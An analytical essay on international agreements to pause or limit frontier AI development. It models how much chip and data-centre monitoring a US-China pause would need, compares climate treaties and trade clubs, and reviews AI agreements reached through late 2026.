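In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released Plan A (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Gan's summary of the plan, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. AI continues to improve until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, when the five-year pause begins. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and research becomes transparent. Semafor describes the pause as a chance for the industry to build safeguards, and reports that people who want faster AI development have already criticized the idea.

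*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes two major risks in a slowdown, a covert project and a breakdown of the deal, and calls a breakdown the greater and more neglected risk. The discovery of a covert project could itself cause a breakdown.

### How much monitoring does a pause need?

Gan fixes the depth of the agreement at a complete pause and models how long two countries would keep paying for the monitoring that sustains it. Monitoring has to detect breakouts often enough to deter them and be cheap enough for both countries to accept.

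Suppose that one country breaks out. Its rival can still respond effectively for the next *w* months, which is the response window. Monitoring discovers breakouts at random, at an average rate of *f* a month, so the chance that this one stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−*fw*). In Gan's illustrative example, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 and a race is worth 1.0. A country that breaks out can therefore expect

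1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*fw*).

Pausing is worth 2.5, so a breakout does not pay if e^(−*fw*) is at most 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the first bound:

*f* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

The second bound comes from the price. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*f* for each country. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than that:

*f* ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556.

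Both bounds can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, and a discovery rate of 0.0319 a month is enough to deter a country that weighs expected gains against expected losses. At that rate, discovery takes 31 months on average, so a breakout has only a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time. That chance is enough because the country would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not.

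But it would not protect the other country from a rival that cheated anyway, since the breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require a rate of 0.19 a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what each gains from the pause. The most monitoring both would pay for leaves a breakout with a 51 percent chance of success. A government that thought its rival reckless, or much more eager for control of AI than Gan assumes, would probably not find that good enough.

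### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the leader starts six months ahead, but the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, but the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so a given research programme can go twice as fast after a year. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same point with more compute, and reaches the leader sooner. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter a breakout:

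| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than continue the pause. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. The leader is still as far ahead as at the start, so a government that watched only the capability gap would see no warning.

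A fixed detection deadline also becomes too slow as a pause continues. If inspectors promise to find any breakout within ten months, they would find one that began at the start of the pause before the follower overtook the leader. But if the breakout began in month 12, the follower would overtake the leader after 8.61 months, before the deadline.

The date when the agreement fails depends heavily on the price of monitoring and the speed of the response:

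| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

At half the price, the limit is 31.8 months because Gan assumes the pause is due to end after 36 months. If a breakout began after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before it could succeed.

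Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example can hold. By Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time would fall to about two months by month 48. For both countries to keep paying until the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. This may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in five years, and shortages of chips or electricity could slow that growth. Gan's example also starts from a less advanced stage of AI than Plan A's pause. Still, the comparison suggests that the inspections agreed for 2035 would have to become much faster or cheaper by 2039.

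When a pause holds also depends on the level of danger. In Gan's high-risk scenario, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because the threat to race is not credible before then. In the scenario where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from pausing that they stop paying for monitoring after about three days. If monitoring cost half as much, they would continue for 5.3 months.

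### Rivals that are closer together

The follower in the main example relies mostly on copying, which slows down as it catches up. A follower with more compute can rely on its own research, which does not slow down. Gan varies this while keeping the follower six months behind:

| The follower | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% of its early progress comes from copying | 12.0 | 18.9 |
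| 61% comes from copying | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% comes from copying | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| No copying, half the leader's compute | 6.0 | Never holds |
| No copying, the same compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never holds |

Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the price would make a pause possible, but by Gan's formula the pause would last only about five months.

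The main example looks optimistic for the United States and China. Its follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, but Epoch AI estimated that China had about a fifth of American computing power in May 2025. If both countries used their chips equally well and China copied nothing, Gan's formula implies that China would catch up in 8.7 months and that a pause would hold for about five months, and any copying would shorten both periods.

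If the two countries have equally capable AI, whichever breaks out immediately takes the lead. Monitoring cannot prevent this, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan measures a decisive lead in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the pause never holds. If it takes a 12-month lead, the pause holds until month 12.4, and if it takes an 18-month lead, until month 22.8.

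A pause is also easier to sustain between equal countries, because neither gains much less from it than the other. If the leader expected to have 55 percent of the control over AI instead of half, the follower would be more tempted to break out and less willing to pay for monitoring, and the pause would fail at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail at month 2.9.

### Matching safety research

An agreement can last longer if it makes the pause more valuable. Gan considers a term that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In the simulations, this reduces the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent.

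Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the agreement example, which lowers the assumed risk under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries are less tempted to break out and will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the pause holds until month 25.5.

Most of this improvement comes from applying the simulation's proportional cut to a larger risk. The simulated risk fell by only 0.7 percentage points, and each point is worth about two months in the example, so the same absolute cut would add only about a month and a half. The term also needs its own inspections, and Gan finds that it stops helping if they raise monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

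### How much the dates depend on guesswork

The price of monitoring in Gan's model is as arbitrary as the values of survival and control. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, so the test of the plan relies partly on its authors' guesses. The share of progress that comes from copying is calculated from those two numbers, not measured. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If growing compute shortens that window too, the pause could fail at month 12.4.

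The model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that any response within the window fully restores an even race. It treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulations the leader can restart and still finish first. Even when monitoring passes both tests, the countries may race because each expects the other to.

Some omissions make the model too pessimistic. It covers only one round of decisions, but countries that expected to renew the agreement would have more to lose by cheating. The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The result that the window shrinks is more reliable because it requires only that compute keeps growing and that a secret project can use it.

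### Should a treaty limit chips as well as training?

A treaty that restricts only training lets both countries keep building the data centres that shorten the window. Harstad, Lancia and Russo found a similar problem in climate treaties. In their model, countries first invest in technology and then decide how much to emit. "Brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, makes emissions more profitable, and clean technology makes them less so. A treaty can leave these investments to the countries if they are patient, but if they are not, it may have to require less brown and more clean technology than would otherwise be efficient, to reduce the temptation to cheat later.

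In the two-country example, suppose an investment changes *c*, what a country gives up by restraining itself. Raising *c* from 4 to 5 raises the lowest δ at which a pair complies from 0.33 to 0.67, while lowering *c* to 3.5 reduces this minimum to 0.17. A data centre that its owner could quickly switch to forbidden training is like brown technology, because it makes breaking the treaty more profitable. Chips that can run only approved models are closer to clean technology.

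Limits on investment have another advantage. In the climate model, a country that builds more than the treaty allows loses the others' cooperation before it can emit more, so it gains nothing by breaking that limit. A limit on chips would work the same way if other countries could see the chips or the data centres before anyone used them. But Harstad and colleagues also find that the countries least harmed by emissions need the strictest limits on brown technology, because they are the most tempted to cheat. For AI, this would mean imposing the tightest chip limits on the government least worried about catastrophe, which would be hard to negotiate.

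Capping compute would lengthen the window considerably in Gan's model. If neither country added compute during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would stay at about 15 months by Gan's equations, well above the critical window. A real cap would achieve less, because better algorithms would let a secret project do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training.

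Plan A nevertheless lets compute grow. It aims to get most of its progress from more compute rather than better algorithms, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* considers this growth good as long as the countries are coordinating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if they stop, the accumulated chips could feed an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. Someone who thinks such an explosion is coming anyway and is 99 percent likely to kill everyone would see little added risk in making it a hundred times faster. But the stockpile looks much worse to someone who thinks a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent the explosion and who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie warn of the same "compute overhang" in any agreement that checks how countries use their chips without restricting what the chips can do.

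Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could then respond to a breakout by shutting down American compute instead of trying to develop AI faster than the United States.

This would strengthen deterrence in Gan's example. If a country caught cheating got 0.6, the payoff for being left behind, instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall from 6.89 to 5.65 months and the pause would hold until shortly after month 24. But if both sides lost their compute, the punishment would also hurt the victim, and both might prefer to forgive the cheating and switch the chips back on. The threat would survive renegotiation more easily if the victim could keep its chips running.

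A cap on chips also weakens deterrence. Harstad and colleagues point out that in models of arms races, smaller arsenals make an attack less tempting but weaken retaliation. Similarly, a leader with fewer chips would be slower to restart after a breakout. In Gan's model, the follower depends on its own research for the last part of its catch-up, so limiting the follower's compute delays the catch-up most. But a follower would be unlikely to accept a limit that applied only to it.

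### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring requires, but cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who counts chips also learns which buildings to attack, and one who audits a training run may learn how to repeat it.

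By the model's rough estimate, the pause could not hold even at the start if each country counted the danger from inspections as a loss equal to 74 percent of the inspections' price. Plan A's transparent research could also shorten the window that its inspections are meant to protect, because it would probably help the follower copy the leader faster. In the model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

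*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges a trade-off between security and transparency, but predicts that a serious effort could achieve a good deal of both. Devices built into chips might help, since they could confirm that a training run followed the rules without letting an inspector see the model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make some of the overlapping parts, so that neither would have to trust the other's. They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would make large-scale tampering risky, but a model thief might need only one compromised device, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

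## What happens when an AI agreement needs more than two members?

Together, the United States and China could stop most frontier AI development, but they may still need other countries. An outsider could catch up with the frontier, firms could move to a country without limits, and a few other countries make things needed to produce AI chips.

Proposals set the limit at very different levels, which affects how many countries could exceed it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares the amounts of training computation at which regulation would start under several proposals. The lowest is 10²¹ operations, which a single H100 chip could complete in about a month. The highest is 10²⁵, which would take 10,000 of those chips the same time.

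The number of countries an agreement needs also grows over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 H100s today would need about 12 in four years.

Firms could also divide their work between countries. A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, so a single country willing to host those researchers could make a big difference.

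The cooperation of suppliers outside Taiwan also matters. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

### Who could punish a third member?

When *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, three countries cannot sustain full restraint if both victims punish a violator together, because each gets 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving. They can sustain it if the treaty designates only one punisher, because that country gets 6 by punishing.

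In this example the punisher suspends its own restraint, which for AI would mean restarting development. If the United States or China cheats, the other is the obvious country to do this. But restarting would be a poor response to cheating by a smaller member. If the United States restarted, China would lose ground to its main rival because of something a third country had done, and would probably restart too.

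Withholding chips avoids this problem. Suppose a smaller member gains 1 by cheating, and the treaty then gives the violator's next delivery of chips to another member. The chips are worth 3 to the violator and 2 to the recipient. The recipient would lose 2 by forgiving the violator, so it insists on the penalty. The violator could buy the chips back, but it would have to pay at least 2, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 1/2.

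The other members lose nothing while the penalty lasts, so they have no reason to pay for a pardon.

The governments of the chip-making countries are well placed to impose this penalty, because their companies can sell the chips elsewhere and lose little as long as demand exceeds supply. The penalty would work less well against China, which makes some of its own AI chips, or against the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

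### Why outsiders can lose chips but not safety

An agreement that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe protects outsiders as well as members. But members can refuse to sell chips to an outsider, rent it computing power or buy its products. Economists call benefits like these, which a group can reserve for its members, club goods.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, makes a related distinction between internal and external penalties. Countries impose an internal penalty by changing their choices within the same game, for example by giving up their own emissions cuts. When there are many countries, this hurts the countries that impose it. An external penalty takes something away in a different game, such as trade, so it can change what a country gains by staying out.

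Barrett argued in 1997 that a credible threat to restrict trade could sustain full participation in an environmental agreement. Nordhaus later estimated how large the penalty would have to be.

### The climate club

In Nordhaus's proposed club, every member keeps its domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a ton. Members also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution was caused by making them. A tariff based only on the carbon emitted in making each product would put little pressure on some large polluters. American coal plants emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity.

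Suppose the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, mainly because it could then impose the tariff on the remaining outsiders.

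Nordhaus simulated this choice for 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Nobody joined when the tariff was zero. The other results depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A 3% tariff secures the full gain from cooperation |
| $25 | 18% | A 3% tariff secures the full gain from cooperation |
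| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff secures more than 90% of the gain |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even with a 10% tariff |

With medium tariffs, a target carbon price of $100 led to a lower global average price than a target of $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

The choice between depth and breadth returns here because the penalty stays the same while the cost of membership rises. In the model where depth varies, a country that leaves saves (*a*/2)*x*². If the others carry on as before, a penalty worth *P* keeps it in only as long as

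*x* ≤ √(2*P*/*a*).

An agreement that is twice as deep needs a penalty four times as large.

Using access to chips as the incentive to join could make this harder. A tariff costs an outsider the same however strict the climate agreement is, but access to chips is worth less if the agreement restricts how members can use them. A country that wants chips mainly to run existing models would still have good reason to join a strict agreement, but a country that wants them to train frontier models would not.

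Nordhaus's results also rely on members profiting from the small tariffs they impose on outsiders. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. Governments that ignored such a rule could start a trade war, and he warns that the danger to the world trading system is serious.

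### Two proposals for AI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a complete draft agreement in November 2025. It aims to prevent superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system closer to existing regulation of aviation and shipping. An international organisation would certify countries that regulate their AI industries properly, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest.

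| | Draft agreement | Certification scheme |
|---|---|---|
| **First members** | United States and China | A few major states |
| **Scope** | All AI development | Civilian AI only |
| **Main limits** | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors must approve runs above 10²² | Licences for developers, large data centres and frontier models |
| **What outsiders lose** | AI chips and the equipment to make them | AI chips, and the right to sell members products that rely on AI |
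| **Last resort** | Sabotage or military strikes | Loss of certification |

Under the draft, sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' data centres, where inspectors could see what they did with it. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access if they needed to put more pressure on outsiders.

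The rules on chip-making equipment are stricter, even between members. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own chip industry and leave. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips, which would make leaving expensive if it complied.

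Taiwan poses a legal difficulty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that it has handled a similar problem in nuclear arms control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying AI products from an uncertified state could lose its own certificate. Governments usually find it hard to organise sanctions, but under this rule sanctions would apply unless governments coordinated to avoid them. Trager and colleagues cite evidence that agreements enforced through trade and finance laws are the most likely to achieve their aims.

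This would discourage a single member from quietly ignoring the rules, but it would not stop all the members from agreeing to waive them, which is the problem Barrett identified. A waiver would be harder to arrange if some members gained from the restrictions, for example because their companies competed with the excluded ones.

The import ban could be as hard to apply as the carbon-based trade limits that Barrett doubted. AI now contributes to so much software and office work that members would struggle to trace which goods relied on uncertified systems. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. A uniform tariff like Nordhaus's would avoid the tracing, but it would also punish exporters that had nothing to do with AI.

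### Waiting until enough countries have joined

Trade limits put little pressure on outsiders while most large markets remain open to them. One solution is a minimum participation rule like the Kyoto Protocol's. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries that want to free ride would accept such a rule. In their model, countries first choose the threshold and then decide whether to join. They choose a binding threshold, and the resulting treaty includes only some countries.

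The running example shows why a would-be free rider might agree to a membership threshold. With five countries, *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, only two would join without a threshold. They would get 2 each, and the three outsiders would get 6 each. If the treaty needs all five, each country gets 11 when it takes effect, which is more than the 6 from free riding on two members. With a threshold of four, each member would get 8 and the outsider 12. A country would prefer the lower threshold only if it was fairly confident of being the one left out.

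But the threshold is also a threat that countries may not carry out. If four of the five ratify and the last refuses, then under the rule the treaty fails and everyone gets nothing. The four could get 8 each by going ahead anyway. If the last country expects them to go ahead, it will refuse.

The threat is more believable when restraint is worth little without the missing country. An AI agreement could therefore set its threshold as a share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 75 percent and China has 15 percent. On those figures, any threshold above 85 percent and up to 90 percent would require both to join without giving a third country a veto. Each would then have good reason to believe that the other would not proceed alone.

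Such a rule gives smaller countries no extra reason to join, since the agreement would take effect without them. It would suit a two-step plan in which a few major players set the standards and then use trade to draw in others. Trager, Kreps and Harack describe such a plan in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. The trade limits could have their own threshold, so the first members would not have to restrict trade with most of the world.

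An agreement built this way could also unravel. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left the certification scheme, others might follow, and that losing a few large markets could be enough to start this.

### Payments and shared benefits

Members can also pay reluctant countries to join. Under the transfers that Weikard and Dellink study, each member must get at least what it could get by leaving, and the members share anything left over. This works only if the agreement produces enough to give every member that minimum.

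Payments between members usually can't hold a larger agreement together when the countries are identical. In the participation game with *a* and *b* equal to 1, an agreement of four gives each member 4.5, or 18 in total. Each could get 6 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 24. Payments can do more when countries differ. In Weikard and Dellink's climate model, the best stable agreement without renegotiation contains five of the twelve regions and achieves 46 percent of what full cooperation would.

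Countries differ widely in what they would give up under an AI agreement. A country with no frontier developers would lose little by banning frontier training, so modest benefits might persuade it to join. A country with a promising AI company would ask for more.

Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technologies and give more countries access to their benefits. It could also monitor firms for governments that lack the staff, which would make membership cheaper for developing countries. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

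Nordhaus excludes payments from his club because he thinks bargaining over them would make it unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 from an agreement and divide it equally, but any two can change the terms. Two of them can then propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could offer one of the others a better deal, and any new division could be overturned in the same way.

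Smaller members of the draft agreement have reason to worry that their share of the benefits could be reduced. The agreement's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can amend the agreement by consensus, so each of the two can veto changes the other wants. Other members can recommend amendments but cannot vote on them, so they have no comparable protection.

This could also weaken the agreement itself. Ordinary members would be much like the outsiders in Miller and Watson's model, who cannot rely on promises that extend beyond the next renegotiation. A group that renegotiates less often can offer rewards further in the future, but ordinary members would still have good reason to prefer chips delivered now to a promise of shared benefits once AI is safe. Giving important suppliers a seat on the Council, which the draft allows, would make longer promises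 more believable.

### Can some members do less?

An agreement can ask less of reluctant countries instead of paying them. Iverson (2024) extends the climate club to two tiers. Countries in the second tier must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their carbon prices, because second-tier countries have to match part of any increase.

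In the model where depth varies, suppose one country leads and ten others must each match half of its restraint. If *a* and *b* equal 1, each unit of the leader's restraint brings it 5 units from the followers, so it chooses a depth of 5 instead of 0. Each follower provides 2.5, at a cost of about 3.1, so it would stay in the agreement if leaving meant facing a tariff that cost it more than this.

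In Iverson's simulations, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union. World emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without cooperation, but only a third of the efficient level.

The same approach would not work well for a limit on AI training. A small emissions cut in one country is still useful, but a second-tier country with a looser limit on training could build more dangerous systems than the leading countries could, and the leading countries' companies would have a reason to move there. Giving developing countries extra time to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did, would create the same problem until that time ran out.

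AI agreements have more room to vary the burdens of membership other than training limits. Under the draft, every member faces the same training limits, but only members of the Executive Council pay for the regular budget. The certification scheme lets governments choose their own methods of regulation as long as these meet the common standard. Both arrangements make membership less burdensome without making forbidden training legal anywhere.

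### When exclusion backfires

Nordhaus notes that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets. Chip-making countries can refuse a sale without losing money only while other buyers want the chips at the same price. If demand fell, these countries would bear most of the cost of enforcing an agreement that benefited everyone, and the other members might have to compensate them. Refusing to trade with a large economy would cost far more than refusing to sell it chips.

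An excluded country can also try to make what others won't sell it. Suppose going without foreign chips costs an outsider 3 a year, and joining would cost it 2.5 a year. At δ = 0.9, permanent exclusion costs 30 in total and joining costs 25, so the outsider joins. But if it could build its own chip industry for 20, it would do that instead. Exclusion therefore can't cost an outsider more than building a substitute would.

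The outsider's choice also depends on how long it expects the exclusion to last. It would lose about 12 from five years without chips, which is less than building its own industry would cost. An open-ended ban puts more pressure on the outsider to join but also gives it more reason to become self-sufficient. Once it had its own industry, it could supply other outsiders, which would weaken the members' penalty against them too.

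Members might make the same calculation, since a government that feared losing its chips in a future dispute would want its own supply in advance. This is another reason for the draft's tight control of chip-making equipment, but a country like China, which already has the beginnings of an industry, may be able to develop it without imports.

Exclusion also takes time to work. An outsider can keep running the chips it already owns for several years, and it may smuggle in more. This delay matters more for AI than for climate change, because the next closest AI developer might reach the frontier within a couple of years.

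The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that many people credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb despite the threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence.

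Their draft would therefore allow members to sabotage or attack AI facilities as a last resort, including those in countries that had not joined. This threat is more believable against a small country than against a nuclear-armed one, which is also more likely to be able to make its own chips.

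## How deep and how broad are the AI agreements reached so far?

No agreement governments had reached by early December 2026 limits how powerful an AI system a country can build. The broad agreements require little of their members, as the environmental models predict, but so do the agreements between just the United States and China.

| Agreement | Members | What it asks of them | Binding? | Checks |
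|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing specific | No | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Nothing specific | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at first, others since | Protect human rights when public bodies use AI | Yes, for countries that ratify | Members report to one another |
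| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | All 193 UN members | Nothing | No | None |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons (2026) | 128 countries | Negotiate | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | 2 | Keep the decision to use them under human control | No | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | 2 | Talk, and warn each other of serious incidents | No | None announced |
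| US–China understanding on military AI (2026) | 2 | Keep humans involved in major military action, by the American account | No published text | None announced |

### The AI summits

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and both the United States and China signed it. The signatories said they would identify the risks together and develop their own policies. The declaration had almost no depth, because a government could sign it without changing anything it did.

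At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went slightly further. They agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them, and to prepare proposals for the following summit. China took part but did not sign. The most specific promise in Seoul, also voluntary, came from 16 companies, which said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

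The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the thresholds. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, endorsed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with nearly 90 others, but all its projects are voluntary.

The list of signatories roughly tripled while the one concrete task on the agenda disappeared. This resembles the trade-off between depth and breadth, but the reason for objecting was different. In the models, a country stays out because complying with a treaty would be too expensive, and the Paris statement would have cost its signatories nothing. The American and British objections were to what the statement said or left out. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the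 British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and national security.

Smaller groups did not agree on much more. Nine countries and the EU set up a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to test models together, but no member has to act on the results.

### A binding treaty that leaves out the race

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's terms. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

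Countries that ratify must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them. These duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can apply the same duties or choose different measures. Each country must also report to the other parties within two years and periodically after that.

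Article 3 of the treaty excludes most of what an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover. The treaty does not apply to national defence or, in general, to research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A country could therefore secretly train the world's most powerful model for its army without breaking the treaty.

The treaty is also shallow where it does apply, at least for the EU, whose AI Act was already stricter. It may require more of countries with weaker laws. It provides little evidence about whether governments would accept limits on AI development, because they accepted a legal obligation only after excluding the activities they were competing over.

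### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI, but their reports may not prescribe policy. Governments and others exchange views at the dialogue.

Every UN member belongs to this arrangement, which requires nothing of them, yet the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Donald Trump again rejected global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China takes the opposite position in public. Xinhua's *China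 is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China gives up little by supporting a forum that cannot impose limits, so its support is weak evidence of which limits it would accept.

The panel could matter more than its powers suggest, because it might narrow the disagreement between the American and Chinese governments about the point at which AI would cause disaster. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperated far better when they knew where disaster began. But the panel would need both governments' trust, and the American vote makes that less likely.

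### Autonomous weapons

Governments came closest to negotiating a real limit in Geneva, where they have spent 13 years discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

On November 21, 2026, its 128 parties agreed to start drawing up rules. Their mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, but they did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

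Most of the countries at the talks wanted a stronger result. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, says that over 100 were pushing for a new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The Guardian's account blames Russia for the weaker result, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries are those that have the technology.

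This outcome is broad and shallow because the convention works by consensus, so the least willing party sets the depth. Gilligan describes this problem, but his remedy of asking less of reluctant countries would not help much here, since their weapons are the ones that matter. Barrett's mechanism did not produce the outcome. The parties in Geneva were not worried that violations would be forgiven, because they had not yet agreed to any obligations.

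The willing countries could write their own treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997 after talks under the same convention had produced only modest restrictions. Whether this would be better depends on how much the reluctant countries would accept if the others waited for them. If a complete ban is worth 100 in each of the four leading military powers and 1 in each of the other 124 countries, a complete ban without the four is worth 124. A weaker agreement that achieves a quarter of a ban in all 128 countries is worth 131. If the weaker agreement achieved less than about 24 percent of a full ban, the narrower treaty would do more good.

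More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, which bans the weapon outright, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Five European countries near Russia then left in 2025 and 2026 because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave if the main military powers stayed out.

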